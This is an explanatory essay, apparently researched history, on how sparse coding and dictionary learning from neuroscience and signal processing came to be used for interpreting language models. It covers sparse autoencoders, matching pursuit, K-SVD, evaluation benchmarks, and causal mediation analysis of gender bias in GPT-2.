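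Sparse coding also assumes that activations are sums of feature directions, and one experiment seemed to contradict this. Researchers had trained a network on moves from the game Othello, and linear probes could not recover the state of the board from its activations. Olah suggested that the network might be using different features from those the probes looked for. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, had the same idea on his own and tested it. He found that the network represented whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, and that a linear probe could read this easily. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to the web version of their paper, Nanda called this a real test, because the evidence was against Olah's prediction when he made it.

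### Neurons as the data instead of the code

In a footnote added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that their use of sparse coding was "the reverse of how sparse coding is typically thought of in neuroscience". Both uses have the same mathematical form, but neuroscientists usually treat neurons as the sparse code for an input, whereas Elhage and colleagues treated neuron activations as the input to be decomposed into sparse features.

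| Part of the problem | Theory of vision | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Dense data | Brightness of each pixel | Activation of each neuron |
| Dictionary | Small image patterns | Directions in the space of activations |
| Sparse coefficients | Activity of each neuron | Strength of each feature |

In the sparse coding theory of vision, each simple cell's activity is already a decoded coefficient, so an experimenter can measure one by recording from a single cell. Interpretability researchers have to compute the coefficients, because the network's neurons carry a mixed signal and the coefficients appear nowhere in the network.

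This difference could well have kept researchers from noticing the match. A researcher who had learned sparse coding as a theory of neurons would expect a good artificial network to have sparse, readable neurons too. Polysemantic neurons would then look like a defect of the network, and the natural fix would be to train networks with sparser activity, which was the first of the two options in the 2022 paper. Later work from Anthropic shows that its researchers spent a good deal of time on that fix, although they never said that neuroscience had led them to it.

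But the footnote is weak evidence that anyone missed the match for this reason. It describes a difference between two fields but does not report that the difference ever confused its writers. The first version, which did not contain the footnote, had already stated the match. Arora, Goh and Yun had all treated a network's vectors as dense data years earlier, apparently without difficulty. In computer science, the method is usually called dictionary learning and has no particular connection with neurons.

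Neuroscientists had also considered dense signals in neurons. The first version of the paper cites a hypothesis that brain areas compute with sparse signals and compress them to send them along a small number of nerve fibres. If that is right, the signals that travel between brain areas are dense, and sparse coding could decode them.

It seems more likely that people had trouble seeing that dictionary learning suited their problem because they assumed a network has at most as many features as neurons. On that assumption, an overcomplete dictionary has no purpose, and the neurons themselves or principal component analysis should be enough. The superposition hypothesis removed the assumption, which supports the idea that people had not recognised the match. It also raised the expected gain from dictionary learning, because it predicted that simpler methods would miss most of the features. We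 can't separate these two effects using the published record.

### What the Anthropic group had not read

The paper was first published in September 2022, and a later web version has additions that show what its authors learned from readers.

Elhage and colleagues knew where sparse coding came from. The original version of "Toy Models of Superposition" cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper to support its assumption that features are sparse. It also cites a 2019 paper, co-written by Olshausen, on storing several whole models in a single set of weights. Elhage and colleagues also thanked three researchers for discussing how the results might connect to their fields: Piotr Indyk and Alex Dimakis, who had worked on compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements), and the computational neuroscientist Dan Yamins.

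Elhage and colleagues did not originally cite earlier attempts to use sparse coding on networks, such as Arora's work on word senses and Yun's on BERT, and they traced the idea of superposition in neurons to Olah's 2020 article. In the web version, they named Arora's work as the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial networks, and credited Goh with extending the idea. They also added a discussion of sparse coding and dictionary learning, and thanked Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing them to related work they had missed.

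Readers also suggested connections with other fields. The web version of *Toy Models of Superposition* lists vector symbolic architectures, a family of models from theoretical neuroscience that manipulate symbols using nearly perpendicular vectors, and frames, which generalise the idea of a basis. Mathematicians already had a name, the Mercedes-Benz frame, for the triangular arrangement that appeared in the toy networks. The authors said they did not understand this work deeply enough to review it in detail.

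Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had found no established term in the literature on neural coding for the idea that features correspond to directions, and that this "may be due to ignorance on our part". They were unsure only about that field's vocabulary, and had already identified sparse coding as the relevant method. After more thought and discussion, they returned to how superposition relates to the older idea of distributed representations, in a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the group's research website.

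The authors therefore knew the method but had missed most of the people who had tried it on networks. Distance between communities does not explain why they left out Goh's blog post on dictionary learning, because he gave detailed feedback on the 2022 paper and its original version cites a different piece of his work. Someone in the group's own circle knew of a precedent, so either nobody thought to mention it or nobody thought it mattered.

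### A simple autoencoder recovers known features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, followed up on the sparse coding option within three months. They published an interim report on a web forum in December 2022, citing Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper for the method and Anthropic's results as their reason for trying it.

They replaced the usual search for coefficients with a sparse autoencoder. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes a list of coefficients c and a reconstruction x̂:

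c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Dc

The columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts M, b and D together to reduce

|x − x̂|² + α Σ |cᵢ|

These are the same two terms as in the function the 1996 algorithm minimized. That algorithm searched for the best coefficients separately for each image patch. The autoencoder instead learns a fixed rule for computing them, so a new data point needs only one pass through a small network.

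The researchers first made artificial data from 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Only a few directions were active in each data point, some were active more often than others, and some tended to occur together. To measure success, they found the dictionary element most similar to each true direction and averaged the similarities.

With a dictionary of 512 elements, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost exactly when the penalty α was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. If the penalty was too small, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs well but used the wrong elements, so low reconstruction error did not mean it had found the true directions. The number of elements mattered less. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many elements as true directions still recovered nearly all of the directions, although larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty.

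The researchers reported "slight surprise" at this success. They had thought the autoencoder might find a different set of directions that reconstructed the data equally well, and a couple of other researchers working on the same problem had also been unsure. Yet the team cited an existing proof, in a textbook by Wright and Ma, that minimising absolute values can recover the true features. Olshausen and Field's algorithm had also passed a similar test in 1996. The people best placed to import the method in 2022 thus knew what sparse coding was for but were not confident about what it could do. Some of that uncertainty was reasonable, since the older results concerned other algorithms.

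The results were much less clear on a real language model. The Conjecture team used a transformer with six layers and 256 numbers per word at each layer, trained on Wikipedia. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so the team had used the artificial data to develop three indirect checks. Two of them were whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same elements, which would probably happen only if they had found the true features, and whether an oversized dictionary contained dead units, which never become active. In the language model, dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed, and even the largest had no dead units in most layers. The team took this as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features, and warned that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

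Sharkey later attributed much of the trouble to ordinary mistakes. In a comment under the report, he wrote that he strongly suspected the autoencoders had trained too briefly. He had also divided the sparsity penalty by the size of the dictionary. This weakened the penalty for larger dictionaries, which needed a stronger one, and made good settings harder to find. He regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 because many readers took it more seriously than he had intended.

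In the same comment, Sharkey estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, but he estimated it to be small. If he was right, other groups would soon have tried sparse autoencoders anyway.

### Language models in 2023

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in a project Sharkey supervised, obtained clearer results on small open language models from the Pythia family. They scored each feature by having a larger language model describe it from examples and then use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. Features from the sparse autoencoders scored higher than single neurons or directions from principal component analysis. The announcement of this work prompted a forum reader to ask about the older literature.

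Cunningham's group also replaced feature values in one run of the model with values from another. On a test in which the model has to name the person who receives an object, they needed to replace fewer features than principal components to shift its answer. The 2021 study of BERT had included no such intervention.

Anthropic followed with its own results in October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they chose as the simplest language model they could not already analyse. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

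They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 elements (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the detailed analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096 elements. During training, they regularly reset dead units towards data points that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, to keep more of the dictionary in use.

The autoencoder learns only from activations, so Bricken and colleagues could use the model's output as a separate test of its features. If a feature stands for a particular kind of text, changing its value should alter the next-word prediction in a way that fits that text. On this basis, they argued that several features had a specific causal role and did not correspond to single neurons. They also concluded that a typical feature was interpretable, and that together the features explained a substantial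 part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether the model is fundamentally made of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

The group had spent part of the 13 months since *Toy Models of Superposition* on the alternative of training models without superposition. They had considered this the cleanest solution and expected it to work, with some loss of performance. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic.

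Bricken and colleagues explained this failure with a model that has one neuron and four equally common features, A to D, only one of which occurs at a time. Each feature determines a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its probability evenly among three words in the rest. Its average loss (the standard penalty for assigning low probability to the correct word) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

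For this group, part of the delay after September 2022 came from trying an alternative that looked better. They already knew the borrowed method and saw that it suited the problem, but they turned to it fully after the alternative had failed. They settled on the autoencoder because classical dictionary learning had also disappointed them.

### The people who carried the method

Trenton Bricken, the first author of the October paper, came from neuroscience. As a graduate student he had written a paper on how the brain might implement something like a transformer's attention mechanism. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the flow of information through a transformer to circuits in the cerebellum and discussed an algorithm for associative memory that Pentti Kanerva devised in the 1980s.

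Bricken says he also worked with Olshausen before joining Anthropic. Olshausen co-authored Bricken's 2022 paper on how networks that learn to remove noise develop sparse representations. The Conjecture team cited and followed up that paper in their report, and thanked Bricken, among others, for comments. He was also one of the people who had told Elhage and colleagues about work they had missed. Within about a year he had done both and become one of five core contributors to the Anthropic study.

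If lack of awareness caused the delay, we would expect someone from the source field to bring the method in, and that is close to what happened. But the order of events is evidence against the strong version of this explanation. Elhage and colleagues had already identified the problem as sparse coding in the original version of their paper, before they thanked Bricken for anything, so he did not have to tell them that the method existed. His training more likely helped with the work itself and with the older literature.

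The audience for the 2022 paper was at least as important for the method's spread. Before publication, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research had discussed early results with the team, and people at all three had reproduced some of the experiments. Yun and colleagues had published a working application in 2021 without such an audience.

### Whether scale was missing

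Bricken and colleagues wrote that "scale really matters" and trained on 8 billion examples, because autoencoders trained on more data gave features that seemed sharper and easier to interpret. That is 200 times as many examples as Yun and colleagues used on BERT and 20,000 times as many as Olshausen and Field used on photographs. The unclear results at Conjecture also suggest that scale matters, if Sharkey was right that his autoencoders needed more training.

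These observations suggest that the method could not have worked well much earlier, but training on 8 billion examples took less computation than it might seem. The main autoencoder had 512 inputs and 4,096 dictionary elements, so its two matrices contained about 4.2 million weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in all. A good consumer graphics card from 2017 could do about 10¹³ operations a second, so it would have finished in under six hours at full speed, or perhaps a day in practice. Storing all the activations at two bytes per number would have taken about 8 terabytes.

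The complete project took far more computation than this, because Bricken and colleagues also had to train the transformer and published features from 90 dictionaries, the largest of which needed 32 times as much computation per example as the main one. Still, a well-equipped university laboratory could probably have trained an autoencoder like the main one soon after transformers appeared in 2017. Limited computing power and the lack of transformers can explain the years before that, but limited computing power is a poor explanation for the delay from 2018 to 2022.

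Yun and colleagues had also found recognisable factors with a two-hundredth of the data, so the method could produce interesting results without billions of examples. But researchers had too little experience with it to know how strong the penalty should be, what to do about dead units, or that more data would keep improving the features. Learning these things required training many autoencoders, which few people had a reason to do before the superposition hypothesis.

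For large models, computing power was a more serious obstacle. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that the work would take a major engineering effort, and Sharkey's team had feared that it would take more computing power than training the models. The 2023 studies did not settle either forecast, because they used models far smaller than those in commercial use.

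## Older sparse coding algorithms after 2023, and how well the method fits

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described their task as mathematically identical to dictionary learning and said they had tried several of its classic methods. Their paper helped set off a rush of work on sparse autoencoders, after which few people in the field could have been unaware of the older literature. Some of the older algorithms still took another one or two years to appear in interpretability research, and lack of awareness is a poor explanation for the delay.

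Bricken and colleagues preferred an autoencoder for two reasons. First, it could easily train on billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. Second, they worried that the classic methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest exact description of a data point is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and a layer of a network does not solve such problems. The autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so they expected the two to be about equally good at reading features. They also mentioned that standard dictionary learning had overfitted.

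### How the older algorithms work

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit in 1993. It finds the coefficients for a given dictionary by choosing one element at a time. If every element has length 1, the steps are:

1. Start with a residual r equal to the activation x.
2. Compute the dot product of r with every dictionary element and choose the element d with the largest.
3. Record that dot product as the coefficient of d, and subtract d's contribution: r ← r − (r · d)d.
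4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k elements have been chosen.

Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 1), and the network produces x = (4, 1) by adding 4d₁ and d₃.

| Residual | Dot product with d₁ | With d₂ | With d₃ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4 | 3.8 | 1 | d₁, coefficient 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | d₃, coefficient 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none left to make |

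At the start, d₂ looks almost as good as d₁, because the two point in similar directions. Once the algorithm has subtracted d₁'s contribution, most of the apparent evidence for d₂ disappears.

However, the algorithm never reconsiders a choice, so it can produce a wrong description. If the network had combined 2d₁ and d₃, the activation would be (2, 1), and its initial dot products with d₁, d₂ and d₃ would be 2, 2.2 and 1. Matching pursuit would choose d₂, which the network did not use, and then add 0.24 of d₁. The remaining squared error is only 2 per cent of the squared length of x, so the reconstruction is close even though the description is wrong.

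The k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed in 2013, selects all its features at once. It has the same encoder and decoder as other sparse autoencoders, but it keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can therefore set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable penalty. Having no penalty on absolute values also avoids shrinking the coefficients below their true size. But if the encoder used the dictionary directions as its weights, with k = 2, it would describe (4, 1) with d₁ and d₂, whose dot products with it are the largest. Training can find better weights, but the same weights must work for every input.

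K-SVD, published by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein in 2006, learns the dictionary as well:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find at most k coefficients for each data point, for example with matching pursuit.
2. Take one element dⱼ and collect the data points that use it.
3. Subtract the contributions of all the other elements from those points, which leaves the part that dⱼ has to explain.
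4. Replace dⱼ with the single direction that fits these leftovers best, and update its coefficients to match. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, supplies both.
5. Do the same for the other elements, then return to step 1.

Olshausen and Field's algorithm adjusted the whole dictionary in small steps, whereas K-SVD sets each element directly to its best fit. A Stanford AI Lab blog post compares K-SVD to k-means clustering in which a data point can belong to several clusters at once.

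### When they reached interpretability

| Algorithm | Published | Use on transformers | Raw delay | Time since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse autoencoder | 2013 | TopK autoencoders, June 2024 | 11 years | 8 months |
| K-SVD | 2006 | Double-Batch K-SVD, May 2025 | 19 years | 19 months |
| Matching pursuit | 1993 | Matching-pursuit encoders, June 2025 | 32 years | 20 months |

These dates are for published work, and Bricken's group had already tried classic methods privately. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind used gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, to recompute the coefficients of autoencoders after training. Double-Batch K-SVD also uses matching pursuit as one step.

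The k-sparse autoencoder came first and was the easiest to adopt, because it changes only one operation in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million dictionary elements on activations from GPT-4. Goh, an early user of dictionary learning, was a co-author.

Specialists brought in the harder algorithms. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, turned matching pursuit into an encoder by "unrolling" it, treating each repetition of the algorithm as a layer of a network. Two of the team, Bahareh Tolooshams and Demba Ba, had worked on unrolled sparse coding for years. Unrolling goes back to a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, and LeCun later co-wrote the study of BERT. So interpretability researchers had access to people who knew these techniques well, but knowing that the literature existed was not enough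 to adapt its algorithms.

### Whether scale ruled out the classic methods

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted K-SVD to language model activations in *DB-KSVD*. Much of the computation in matching pursuit consists of dot products, so they precomputed the dot products between all pairs of dictionary elements, and between elements and data points. The algorithm can then update its scores with a simple addition each time it chooses an element. They also updated different elements in parallel on many processors and processed the data in batches of 65,536 points.

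They ran the new version on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 4,096 dictionary elements and 20 active per vector. The run took about 8 minutes on a cloud computer with 128 processor threads and no graphics card. They estimated, by extrapolating from a smaller problem, that a straightforward implementation of K-SVD would need more than 30 days.

But Bricken's group used 8 billion vectors, about 3,000 times as many as 2.6 million. At the same speed, that many would take about 17 days, which is slow but feasible. Valentin and colleagues also found that reconstruction stopped improving after roughly 1.3 million vectors, with dictionaries of either 4,096 or 16,384 elements. That is some evidence against needing billions, although good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. They also cite a theoretical result that the minimum number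 of examples grows with the square of the dictionary size. By that rule, going from 4,096 elements to the 131,072 in Bricken's largest dictionary would multiply the minimum by about 1,000.

To judge the quality of their dictionaries, they used tests from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures for sparse autoencoders. They reported six:

- how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations;
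- how accurately another language model can describe the features (autointerpretability);
- how well a few features can detect a known concept (sparse probing);
- whether the dictionary keeps related concepts apart;
- whether removing features can rid a classifier of a misleading correlation;
- whether an attribute of something can be changed without changing its other attributes.

Double-Batch K-SVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on everything except autointerpretability and one of the sparse probing results. It was also generally competitive with newer autoencoders, except on autointerpretability. The Stanford blog post claimed competitive results on all six measures, but the paper's April 2026 revision makes an exception for autointerpretability. Many elements of the K-SVD dictionary were nearly parallel to another element, which Valentin and colleagues suspect made them harder to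 describe.

Results on an image model, DINOv2-B, were also mixed. With 32 active features, K-SVD explained 81.7 per cent of the variance and the autoencoder 79.4 per cent, but the autoencoder was better at detecting a class of image from a single feature (93.2 against 89.3 per cent accuracy).

Scale was therefore a real obstacle to using K-SVD as it stood, but good programming could remove it, apparently without new hardware. Few people had much reason to do that programming while autoencoders were easier to write and seemed to work. Once reprogrammed, K-SVD performed about as well as autoencoders, as we would expect if people had delayed because they expected little gain.

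### The gap between one pass and full inference

The autoencoder's one-pass encoder is faster than a full search for the coefficients, but it can be less accurate. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proved that when a network has more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, the one-pass encoder must sometimes fail even though the correct coefficients can be recovered.

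The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why. Suppose that feature strengths cannot be negative and that at most two features are active. Every point in the plane then has exactly one correct description, which a full search can find. The encoder unit for d₁ computes ReLU(w · x + b). To output the correct strength of d₁ when it occurs alone, the unit needs w · d₁ = 1 and b = 0. To remain correct when d₂ or d₃ is also active, it needs w · d₂ = 0 and w · d₃ = 0. But the three directions add up to zero, so these last two conditions would make w · d₁ zero as well, and no choice of weights can meet all the conditions.

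O'Neill and Klindt measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When the methods had to learn the dictionary and the coefficients together, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the autoencoder. It also recovered the dictionary better by a similar margin.

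Using activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they then trained a standard encoder and a more powerful one with an extra layer. With about 40 features active in each, the more powerful encoder reduced the relative reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051. GPT-4 could describe the features of both about equally well. This shows that a somewhat stronger encoder need not produce less readable features. They did not test full sparse coding on GPT-2.

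### Whether a strong algorithm finds the wrong features

O'Neill and Klindt thought Bricken's group had been too cautious. They argued that a transformer's activations result from many rounds of computation, so there is little reason to limit the decoding method to a single simple layer. A transformer's later layers could extract a feature in several steps. This weakens the worry that a strong algorithm will find features the transformer does not use, but it does not settle whether the transformer uses any particular feature the algorithm finds.

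In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa's team deliberately looked for features that a simple encoder would miss. They considered concepts arranged in a tree, where the directions for a general concept and a more specific one may be perpendicular while those for two specific concepts overlap. A one-pass encoder has trouble with the overlap and tends to learn nearly perpendicular directions. Matching pursuit can separate overlapping directions because it subtracts each chosen direction's contribution before choosing the next. Its later choices depend non-linearly on the activation, so it can find features that no single linear readout could detect. The team considered this an advantage, although Bricken's group had feared something similar.

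On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the features the matching-pursuit encoder selected first resembled whole digits, and the later ones added pen strokes. The encoder also reconstructed the images better than four kinds of one-pass autoencoder. However, David Chanin's forum post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) reported that on language models, all the matching-pursuit autoencoders did noticeably worse than ordinary ones on sparse probing.

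*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a likely reason using artificial data with known features. The data had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and many could appear only if a more general feature was active. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but was poor at recovering the true features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and matching pursuit's reconstructions improved while its features got worse. It was using accidental overlaps to build the activation from the wrong elements, as in the (2, 1) example above.

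Bricken's group had therefore been right to distrust strong algorithms, but for a slightly different reason. They feared that these algorithms would find real features that the network cannot use. On the artificial data, the algorithms instead produced elements that do not correspond to the true features, which is closer to the overfitting the group had also reported.

The evidence against strong algorithms is mixed. Sparse coding recovered features better than an autoencoder in O'Neill and Klindt's tests, and Double-Batch K-SVD did well on sparse probing despite using matching pursuit. Part of the difference may come from the size of the dictionary. O'Neill and Klindt had 16 independent features to find, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a dictionary with 4,096 elements, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any dictionary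 has elements. When a dictionary is too small to represent every feature, a stronger algorithm has more ways to account for the missing ones with the wrong elements.

### Whether the problems really match

All of these algorithms assume that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions. If that is true, theory gives good grounds for expecting sparse coding to work. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two dictionary elements, measured as the absolute value of their dot product. Several standard algorithms are guaranteed to find the correct k coefficients, given the right dictionary, if

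k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary with many more elements than that, the overlap μ is at best about 1/√2304, or 1/48, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active features. The true limit can be higher. For the three directions at 120 degrees, μ is ½ and the guarantee covers only one feature, yet two could be recovered when strengths were non-negative. Learning the dictionary at the same time is harder and takes many more examples.

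David Klindt and colleagues made a more general case for sparse coding in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They drew on identifiability theory, which concerns when data determine their hidden causes. According to this theory, a network trained to classify its inputs can recover their underlying features up to a linear transformation, and sparse coding could then undo that transformation. The theorems depend on assumptions about the data and the training, so researchers still have to check whether the results hold in real networks.

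Some representations in neural networks do not fit the assumption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites work showing that language models represent the days of the week with multidimensional features, and that a small network trained to copy sequences stored information that no linear readout could recover. A dictionary of single directions would at best split such features across several directions.

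*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reported a more awkward result, from a test that the 2021 study of BERT had lacked. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored features much as Cunningham's group had, by how well a language model's description of a feature identified the words that activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

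High scores therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Language is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and a random network may pass this structure on. The result casts more doubt on the usual scores than on sparse coding, because Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts would, while features of the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. The scores were also less similar in small models, and earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of chess-playing transformers had found clear differences between trained and random weights.

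Another objection is that simpler tools can do the same work. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 probing tasks for language models. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods, then checked whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options improved the final results. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels or unfamiliar kinds of text, they did worse than logistic regression, a standard classification method.

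Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and it lowered the priority of further research on sparse autoencoders. The two results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda were on that team and also co-wrote the study of 113 tasks.

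Yun and colleagues argued in 2021 that dictionary learning can reveal properties nobody thought to look for, and the probing results do not refute this. Kantamneni and colleagues said that sparse autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks. But when they tried autoencoders on some exploratory work, such as finding faulty labels and misleading patterns in datasets, simpler methods matched them.

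By 2026 researchers disagreed about the source of the problem. In their revised paper, Valentin and colleagues suggested that K-SVD and autoencoders perform similarly because both are near the limit of what is possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blamed the autoencoders. They built artificial activations as sums of feature directions, yet the best autoencoder detected the true features with an F1 score of only about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the correct labels, scored 0.97, so the information was present and easy to read. They also warned that SAEBench scores vary considerably between training runs, which makes similar scores weaker evidence of a common limit.

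Autoencoders can fall short even on artificial data that match the sparse coding assumption exactly, so their failures on language models do not establish whether language models meet that assumption. The examples of multi-dimensional features suggest that language models meet it only partly.

If so, some of the delay was reasonable. Researchers who did not use K-SVD or matching pursuit in 2023 missed somewhat better reconstructions but, on present evidence, few clearly better features. The same uncertainty makes it harder to fault researchers who kept using probes after the 2021 BERT study, since probes were still at least as good at detecting known properties in 2025.

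## Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions

By 2020, researchers in natural language processing often complained that probes can find information a network never uses. Two research groups responded by changing activations and observing the output. One took its method from causal mediation analysis, which researchers in psychology, epidemiology and computer science had developed by 2001. The other started from the idea that an algorithm is a causal model and arrived at almost the same experiment.

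### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrated mediation with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is the mediator. A doctor may want to know how large each effect is.

Psychologists have had a standard recipe for this since 1986, when Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a set of regressions for testing mediation. If x is the treatment, z the mediator and y the outcome, the core of the recipe is a pair of straight-line equations:

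z = ax, y = cx + bz

The direct effect of one unit of x is c, and the indirect effect is a × b. This method is easy to use, but it assumes that the mediator affects the outcome equally at every level of the treatment, and that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, if sicker patients take more aspirin and recover less often, aspirin will look more harmful than it is.

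In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects without regression equations, by comparing the outcomes that the same person would have under different conditions. They showed that adjusting for the mediator, then the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. Assigning a drug at random does not solve the problem when the mediator is something patients choose for themselves, such as taking aspirin.

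Pearl's definitions from 2001 are the ones that interpretability researchers use. Write z(x) for the value the mediator takes under treatment x, and y(x, z) for the outcome with treatment x and mediator value z. For a change in treatment from 0 to 1:

total effect = y(1, z(1)) − y(0, z(0))

natural direct effect = y(1, z(0)) − y(0, z(0))

natural indirect effect = y(0, z(1)) − y(0, z(0))

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the new treatment.

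Suppose that y = 2x + 3z + xz and that z = x. The outcome for each combination is:

| | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 6 |

Moving x from 0 to 1 moves z as well, so the total effect is 6. The direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 3. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction term xz, which contributes only when both have changed. Baron and Kenny's equations have no such term, so their two effects always add up to the total.

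When x and z interact, the size of the indirect effect also depends on the starting point. Raising z from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the outcome if x is 0, while lowering z from 1 to 0 subtracts 4 if x is 1. Robins and Greenland called these the "pure" and the "total" indirect effect, respectively.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to several sizes of GPT-2. The input text took the place of the drug, a network component replaced the aspirin, and the model's prediction was the outcome. They cited the weakness of probes as their reason.

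Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 22.4 per cent to "she" and 3.1 per cent to "he". Vig and colleagues divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it, which gives about 0.14. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", and the ratio rose to 13.1. Pearl's definitions use differences, but these ratios varied so much between sentences that they used a proportional measure:

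total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find the direct effect for a neuron, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". To find the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and overwrote the neuron with its value for "man". For example, if overwriting one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1, or about a hundredth of the total effect.

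The total effect reflects both bias and the usual use of "he" for a man. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the original sentence, but its total effect would still be 12.1 if it gave the same ratio for "man" as the tested model. The logarithms of the effects correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, so the effects did have some connection with stereotypes.

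The neuron experiments used 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was about 112 in small GPT-2 and 225 in the largest version. It was 0.12 in a copy of small GPT-2 with random weights, so training must have produced nearly all of the effect. In the trained small model, overwriting 4 per cent of the neurons had as large an effect as overwriting all of them. Most of these neurons were in the first hidden layer or in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. In a gender-neutral variant, with "person" in place of the profession and "they" as the pronoun, the effects were instead spread across all the layers.

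Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much the computation for one word draws on other words. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities shifted. This is a cleaner test of bias, because a model without stereotypes would treat both pronouns alike and have a total effect of zero. On one of the two datasets, the total effect was 0.25 for the small model, 1.05 for the largest and 0.07 for a model with random weights.

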